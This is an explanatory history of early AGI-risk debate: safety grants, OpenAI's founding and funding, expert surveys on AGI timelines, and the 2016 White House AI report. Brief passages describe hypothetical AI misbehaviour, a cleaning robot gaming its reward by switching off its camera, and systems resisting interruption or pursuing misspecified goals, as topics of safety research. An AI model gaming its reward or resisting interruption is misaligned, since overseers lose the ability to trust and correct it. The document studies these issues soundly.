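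The press left out much of this. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* had a sober headline but said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". Musk also read more into the letter than its wording supported. On 15 January he gave the institute $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* reported that he had donated the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks".

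### The safety grants and the letter on weapons

On 1 July 2015 the institute announced that it would give about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Musk supplied $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It described the programme as the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later rounds.

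Like the priorities document, the grants covered both near and distant concerns. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, listed three projects on how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them, one on making AI systems explain their decisions, and one on the economic effects of AI. Dietterich received a grant to study how a system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had one of the few projects expressly about superintelligence.

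The sums varied a great deal. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported $136,000 for a study of human control over autonomous weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. The centre was more clearly about AGI. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the money would make Bostrom's institute the world's largest working on policy and technical responses to "smarter-than-human" AI.

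Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but acknowledged a problem with the process. The institute had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight that was a significant gap, because deep learning underlies all the leading systems that people now worry about.

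Later in July the institute published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), thousands of scientists and others signed it. The letter made a demand that the January one had avoided, but it had little to do with AGI, since a drone that picks its own targets can be a narrow system, even one that works poorly. However, the campaigns shared an organiser and many supporters, and newspapers had been illustrating stories about both with robots from the *Terminator* films, so the public had little reason to tell them apart. The longer-term argument reached a United Nations briefing in October.

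### The founding of OpenAI

Musk next responded to the danger by helping to start OpenAI, a non-profit research company in California. The company announced itself on 11 December 2015, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google and had been at the Puerto Rico conference. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) called existing systems "impressive but narrow". It expected researchers to keep reducing these systems' limitations until, in the extreme case, AI matched people on virtually every intellectual task, which it called "human-level AI". Since nobody could predict when this would come, OpenAI wanted to have a leading institution ready that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

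The grants funded safety research, while OpenAI's founders meant to be among those who built AGI. This gave them influence that an academic centre could not have, but it also added a competitor to a field in which Sotala and Yampolskiy had considered an arms race one of the worst possibilities.

OpenAI's backers, who included Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business, committed $1 billion. OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years", which many later accounts leave out. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

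The non-profit received much less. OpenAI put the total at under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. It published these figures while fighting a lawsuit by Musk, but independent evidence supports them. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of about $133 million from 2016 to 2020. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, reported that Musk put his own contributions at $38 million at the trial. Musk had sued over OpenAI's departure from its non-profit mission. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that he lost in May 2026.

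In its first three full years OpenAI spent about $91 million, or 9 per cent of the $1 billion pledged to it. It spent $11.2 million in 2016, more than half of it on pay, including $1.9 million for Sutskever.

### Did the warnings come before the money?

Major investment in AI was already under way when the early warnings about AGI came, and the people giving them knew it, though defenders of the warnings sometimes say they came before any major investment in AGI. Hawking and colleagues wrote in May 2014 of an "IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments". When the safety grants came out a year later, Tegmark told a reporter that "so far all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent" (Malay Mail, 2015).

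Most of that money paid for speech recognition, image search, advertising and other narrow products. Money for AGI is harder to identify, because a company can pursue AGI and useful products with the same staff. The main difficulty is DeepMind, which Google bought before Hawking's article, Bostrom's book or any of the letters, so one very large AGI deal clearly preceded the public alarm. But the purchase price went to DeepMind's shareholders and did not pay for research, so DeepMind's later spending is a better guide to AGI funding.

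| Year | DeepMind: staff and related costs | OpenAI: total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £44.2 million | – |
| 2016 | £104.7 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | roughly £200 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | £398 million | $51.5 million |

The DeepMind figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. The 2018 figure comes from Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, which reported that staff costs had nearly doubled in a year. The column overstates what DeepMind spent on AGI because some of this work was for Google's own products. Even so, DeepMind's staff costs grew ninefold in the three years after the January letter.

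OpenAI has written that it realised only in early 2017, partly through work on a program that played the video game Dota, that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing. The defenders' claim is therefore right if it means that the warnings came before spending on the scale that AGI developers now consider normal, most of which dates from 2019 or later, but some people were already paying for AGI research when the warnings were made.

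Safety research received far less money. The July 2015 grants came to a little over $2 million a year if spread over three years, and DeepMind spent more than that on staff every two weeks.

The first systematic count of AGI projects came two years later, in Baum's (2017) *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, a working paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum searched conference proceedings, journals, websites and news reports, and found 45 active projects with members in 30 countries. Most were small or medium-sized. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic programme based in Lausanne. Of these, DeepMind and the Human Brain Project were under way before 2014, and only OpenAI grew out of the debate about risk.

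Most of the 45 projects were doing nothing about safety. The academic projects were especially inactive, but a group of corporate projects that professed to benefit humanity did work on it. The Puerto Rico meeting may have had some influence, since DeepMind's founders helped to organise it, but Legg had already been worried about AI for years. Baum called 45 a lower bound because he could find only projects that had published something. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72, but the increase is not a reliable measure of growth because the second survey found many projects that the first had missed.

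### Critics of the alarm

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who built AI systems. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years. He thought people who were alarmed had seen real advances in one aspect of AI and assumed that the rest of intelligence would soon follow. Andrew Ng made much the same point a few months later when he compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

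Others thought the alarm did harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours faster technological progress, gave its annual Luddite Award for 2015 to "alarmists" about AI, among whom it counted Musk and Hawking. It feared that talk of an apocalypse would frighten the public and politicians into withdrawing support for research. Open Philanthropy saw a similar risk that its own grant could encourage "counterproductive regulation", though it expected safety research to make such regulation less likely on balance.

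Russell and colleagues "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI", which some people had applied to their agenda. They believed that researchers whose work was gaining influence over society had a duty to make that influence beneficial. Tallinn compared advanced AI to a rocket, which needs steering as well as acceleration. Tegmark partly agreed with those who complained of a distraction. He said in the July announcement that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", not that it would happen.

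DeepMind and OpenAI both increased their spending every year from 2016 to 2018, so the fear that the warnings would reduce the field's funding proved unfounded, at least for the companies. The warnings had helped OpenAI attract its donors.

The organisers answered Brooks's objection about timing with a forecast. In an explanation for the public that Pressenza reprinted, they wrote that most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference had guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. They argued that safety research might take decades, so it was prudent to begin at once. But researchers who accepted an invitation to a conference on the future of AI may have expected AGI sooner than those who did not attend.

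## When did experts expect AGI to arrive?

In surveys from 2009 to 2016, AI researchers typically gave AGI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and the early 2060s. In 2016, the White House similarly judged that General AI was at least decades away. But the survey dates varied widely depending on who replied and how the question was worded. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and AI has reached some milestones in mathematics decades before researchers expected.

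### The surveys of 2009 to 2016

In *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the March 2009 AGI conference. The median dates for a 50 per cent chance of success were 2030 for AI passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality research. *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, gives median dates of 2020 for a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. When respondents were asked to imagine $100 billion of funding, their predictions changed by only a few years, although a typing error sometimes gave the sum as $1 billion.

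*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. The questionnaire covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "AGI" because it might associate the questionnaire with a particular group. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, assuming science continued without major disruption. The table shows the median answers.

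| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

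The median respondent thought there was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. On average, respondents put the probability of a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity at 31 per cent. People at the AGI conferences put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the most-cited authors.

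For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed mainstream machine learning researchers. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015, and 352 replied (21 per cent). Their definition of HLMI was stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by about 2061. The paper came out in May 2017, so it was not available to the officials who wrote the main reports of 2016.

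### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who had argued in 2014 that fears of AI were misplaced, ran his own poll in 2016. He asked 193 fellows of the AAAI, a distinction for senior researchers, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent:

- in the next 10 years: 0 per cent
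- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent
- never: 25 per cent

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that basis, he argued in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity and that Bostrom had relied on unrepresentative surveys.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom's survey did ask, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey were probably too early.

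Dafoe and Russell argued that the two surveys agreed about timing. The most-cited authors had given 2050 as their median date for an even chance of HLMI, so most AAAI fellows could be expected to put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Etzioni's format also hid uncertainty, because someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have had to give the same answer, "more than 25 years", as someone who saw no chance at all.

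Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that both sides wanted to assess the risk using data. A quarter of the fellows in his poll answered "never", which is some evidence for scepticism. Only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that HLMI would never reach a 50 per cent chance. Etzioni's poll asked about superintelligence, a higher bar than HLMI, which may explain part of the difference.

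The more important disagreement was about whether preparation could wait if AGI was far off. That depends on how long preparation takes as well as on how long there is until AGI. If AGI were 40 years away and making it safe took 30, work would have to begin within ten years. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this case. It put HLMI later than most AI scientists did, but argued that safety, like climate change, would need several decades of research and coordination. Dafoe and Russell made the same comparison, arguing that people don't ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

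This argument depends on how long preparation would take, which was at least as uncertain as the date of AGI. But it does show that "no reason for concern" does not follow from "not within 25 years". Many researchers did not make that inference. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks and 12 per cent wanted less, although the combined forecast for HLMI was 45 years. Ten years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

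### Who replied, and to what question

The people who answered these surveys, like those at the Puerto Rico conference, may have expected AGI sooner than their colleagues did. AI Impacts made this point about the 2009 survey, whose 21 respondents included six doctoral students and a patent attorney. It also applies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which 72 of the 170 replies came from people at an AGI conference. That group's median of 2040 was eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. About two thirds of all the replies came from people at events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

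Other audiences were far more doubtful. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth project, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41 per cent chose more than 50 years and another 41 per cent chose never. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's result reflected the AGI enthusiasts in their sample, so he put their definition to a broader group. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) reported median dates of 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Non-experts were more optimistic, with a median of 2039.

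Low response rates may also skew the forecasts, because researchers with strong views may be more willing to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by not mentioning the survey's subject in their invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but neither was related to a person's forecast. Forecasts varied much more with where researchers had taken their first degree. Those who had taken it in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74.

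The wording of the question had the largest effect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, instead of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI). The forecast for a 50 per cent chance went from 45 years to 122. These answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The respondents were inconsistent even about their own work. Depending on the region, they expected it to take another 80 to 124 years before the job of AI researcher could be automated, long after the date they gave for HLMI.

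A smaller change in the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a certain chance of arriving, such as 50 per cent, while others gave the probability that it would arrive by a certain year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the regression by Grace and colleagues implies that the first produced waiting times about 29 per cent shorter. Müller and Bostrom had used only the first, so their dates may be somewhat early for this reason as well.

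The method of averaging also affects the reported year. Müller and Bostrom's median for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates pulled it up. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. A single year quoted from any of these surveys therefore looks much more precise than the opinions behind it.

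### The record of earlier predictions

Well-known AI researchers had been wrong about this before. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The same year, I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Because the archive includes only incorrect predictions, it can't show how often predictions fail, and the field as a whole was more cautious than these three. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, most of those who answered thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away.

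In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the question more systematically, using 95 predictions that gave a date for AGI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their forecasts looked much like those of laypeople and like the ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this because people become good at forecasting by making many similar predictions and soon finding out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People predicting AGI can't learn this way because it has never arrived.

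Müller and Bostrom knew about the tendency to predict AGI "in 25 years or so", and the overall median in their survey was 27 years away. The survey is therefore good evidence of what researchers believed, but weak evidence of when AGI would arrive. The poor record of past predictions doesn't justify confidence that AGI is far off either, since it gives no reason to trust late dates more than early ones.

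### Milestones predicted in 2016

Narrower forecasts are easier to check. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and at least 24 people considered each one. The table compares some of the median forecasts with what happened.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019: Pluribus beat leading professionals in six-player games |
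| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Close in 2019: AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of players |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed: a leading robot system of late 2022 managed 30 to 40 garments an hour |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | By about 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Missed |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020: Agent57 did so on the standard set of 57 |
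| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023: GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays |
| Beat top Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely produce and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Arguably 2026 |

About half of median forecasts should be too early and about half too late, but these errors follow a pattern. Software did most things sooner than researchers expected, while robots did the household and assembly tasks later than expected. The forecasts for video games and poker were off by a few years at most, but those for mathematics were off by decades.

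The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates, so hard that the median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The research milestone is harder to judge, because the machine must also come up with the theorems itself, and do so routinely. But AI now produces proofs of the required quality. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

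Experts have sometimes expected AI to advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger deliberately selects the loudest claims, so it reflects confident individuals rather than the field. It also suggests that forecasters go wrong when they infer a system's effect on a profession from its test performance.

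### How the forecasts moved

For several years after 2016 the survey dates barely changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reported a survey from late 2019, found an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and another survey in 2022 gave the same year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and found an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous survey. The most likely explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. The wording of the question still affected the answers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the question about automating all labour produced a date more than 69 years later than the one about tasks.

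In a March 2025 AAAI survey, 76 per cent of 475 researchers still thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Taylor Voss's news article *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026). Researchers who held this view could still have expected a new approach to produce AGI soon.

The most careful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the results from April and May. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much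 to run as human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't, the forecast gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. The forecast is also about when a majority of experts will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does, because they disagree about what AGI is.

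The same panel has underestimated near-term progress. It was asked to forecast METR's measure of how long a software task an AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd, a panel member, compared its forecasts and several others with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

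Other groups expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it. Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own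 contribution.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from definitions, since automating AI research is one job and the panel's AGI must do nearly all office work. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate. The rest is disagreement about whether automated research would quickly lead to everything else, as Good believed. Forecasters' recent accuracy does not settle this disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked people to predict that year's test results and the date of HLMI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the results no better than those who expected it later.

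## What did the US government conclude about AGI?

In October 2016 the White House concluded that General AI was at least decades away and that fears of superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. It still wanted the government to fund long-term research and watch for signs that General AI was coming. It argued mainly that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. This was a good argument for modest precautions such as safety research, but a poor one for burdensome measures such as licensing, which make sense only if there is a real danger. The argument also relied on the government getting years of warning.

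### The 2016 review

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the review. In May 2016 the government created a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, whose members ranged from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration. One of its jobs was to watch for milestones in AI.

More than 2,000 people attended five public workshops that OSTP and its partners, mostly universities, held between 24 May and 7 July. The workshops covered law and governance, AI for social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and economic effects. Conn (2016) described the first two for the Future of Life Institute in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*. Oren Etzioni opened the first by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later, so the government should concentrate on matters such as jobs and privacy. Many speakers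 agreed. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who chaired an ethics panel at the AI company Lucid, thought that work on near-term problems would also help with AGI. For example, finding ways to make current systems explain their decisions could make later ones easier to understand.

The workshop on safety and control took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. One speaker was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he had just published with five colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot to show how a system can go wrong without anyone intending harm. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. If it learns by experiment, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that extensive testing was the best safeguard for systems this hard to understand,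 and that developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and write tests for each.

### What the public submissions said

OSTP also asked for written comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprinted passages chosen because they discussed safety and the long term, so the excerpts probably make AGI look more prominent than it was in the full set.

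Some respondents thought AGI needed attention soon. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, which is useful now but would be reckless with a superintelligent machine. He wanted them to learn from computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Bostrom listed four research topics that were ready for funding:

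- supervising a system when human feedback is scarce
- making sure a system has no incentive to resist interruption
- stopping a system from gaming its reward
- working out what people want from how they behave, even when they behave irrationally

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also asked for public funding, so that researchers could start on the problem early instead of reacting to failures. Manuel Beltran, a Boeing employee, made one of the gloomiest comments, writing that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

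Business and professional groups were more sceptical. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that AI works within limits set by people, and that fears of rogue AI assume a machine could acquire a will and consciousness of its own. Nate Soares of MIRI, however, wrote in his submission that the concern had little to do with consciousness, and that systems might "pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals were not quite what people wanted. A system could do this while staying within the limits of its program.

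Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, objected that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not discuss it in alarming terms. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, and that the public had wrongly concluded from successes on narrow problems, such as AlphaGo's, that machines already had general intelligence.

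These groups disagreed much less about what the government should do. The AAAI called for urgent research on making AI safer, and even suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. MIRI recommended against broad regulation. If these two were typical, a reader of the submissions could reasonably conclude that policy did not depend on settling the argument about AGI.

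### What the White House recommended

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Most of the report's 23 recommendations concern existing technology, such as drones, self-driving cars and the software that some judges use in sentencing. Only a few paragraphs deal directly with General AI, which the report defines as a "notional future" system as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks.

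The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, that is, before late 2036.

The evidence in the report does not justify that much confidence. It cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which half of the respondents saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 would probably not call it very unlikely by 2036. Officials had some reason to discount this survey, since many of the replies came from AGI enthusiasts. But they also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin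 flips, and this applies to late dates as much as early ones. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now".

The council described the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people could lose control of their future or die out. It thought an explosion far from certain, and suggested that machines might instead keep improving gradually after overtaking people. It concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for a speculative risk was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council accepted that superintelligence deserved some attention, but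 did not think it should be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

Three recommendations were about keeping watch. The subcommittee would monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, the government would follow progress in other countries, and companies would tell the government if they expected to reach a milestone soon. When officials asked researchers what might show that General AI was approaching, they got three kinds of answer:

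- **Broader tasks.** A single system copes with more varied and less structured work. An example would be a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- **Unified methods.** One method does work that used to require several.
- **Specific technical advances.** Researchers solve a hard problem that opens new ways forward. They most often mentioned transfer learning, in which learning one task makes others easier. A system that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

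The council also wanted more basic research, which companies tend to neglect because it takes too long to pay off. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The council proposed regulating AI by adapting the existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft. Most commenters thought it inadvisable to regulate AI research or practice broadly at that time.

### Obama's interview

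President Obama gave a similar opinion in an interview that WIRED published online the same day. He was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and, according to MIT News, chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future* quotes him distinguishing specialised AI, which had been "seeping into our lives", from the generalised AI of science fiction, in which computers decide that people are not very useful.

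The magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, asked about the warnings from Musk and Bostrom. Obama replied that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If that took three or five decades, he said, our children or grandchildren would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

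This made the policy's assumptions more explicit than the report did. A government can leave a problem to the next generation only if the problem takes that long to arrive and people have time to respond once they notice it.

### A welcome from MIRI and a criticism from Hibbard

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its policy recommendations on AGI reasonable, even though MIRI thought AGI could cause human extinction and the council had told officials not to let such fears drive policy. But the White House had also discussed the subject seriously, recommended research on long-term risks and cited both MIRI's work and Amodei's paper. MIRI had asked for research and cooperation between developers, and the White House supported at least the research.

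Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was much less impressed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked the report for repeating a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He thought AI was better compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He expected machines eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people. He also expected a few minds to become far more intelligent than the rest, because people could use the wealth that intelligence brought them to buy larger artificial brains.

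Hibbard argued that OSTP's proposals on transparency were too weak because it had underestimated AI. The report recommended openness for some systems that state and local governments bought with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, including private ones. He acknowledged that publishing how AI worked could help people misuse it, so he also proposed that the government search for powerful AI systems around the world, much as it does for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

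It is doubtful whether publishing the workings of every advanced system would make people safer, since a detection programme might find a dangerous copy too late. Still, his proposal is a counterexample to the council's argument, because a worldwide search for powerful AI might be sensible if AI were comparable to the human brain but would be absurd if it were comparable to the mobile phone.

### Were the same policies right either way?

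The council's argument is attractive because, if correct, it lets officials choose good policies without deciding who is right about superintelligence. One way to test it is to ask whether a government convinced that AGI is dangerous would adopt the same policies as one convinced that it is not.

Both governments would want good computer security. It protects hospitals and banks now, and it would make it harder for a thief to steal a dangerous AI system or for such a system to break into a power grid. But the worried government might guard AI laboratories as closely as nuclear weapons laboratories, which would be excessive if the AI laboratories only made translation software. Both governments would also have reasons to protect privacy, but privacy rules would do little to keep a superintelligence under control.

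Safety research fits the argument better. A cleaning robot that covers up messes instead of removing them is a nuisance, but a much more capable system with the same fault could be very dangerous, so work on the robot may also help with the more capable system. The AAAI doubted that superintelligence was a threat and MIRI did not, but both asked for such research.

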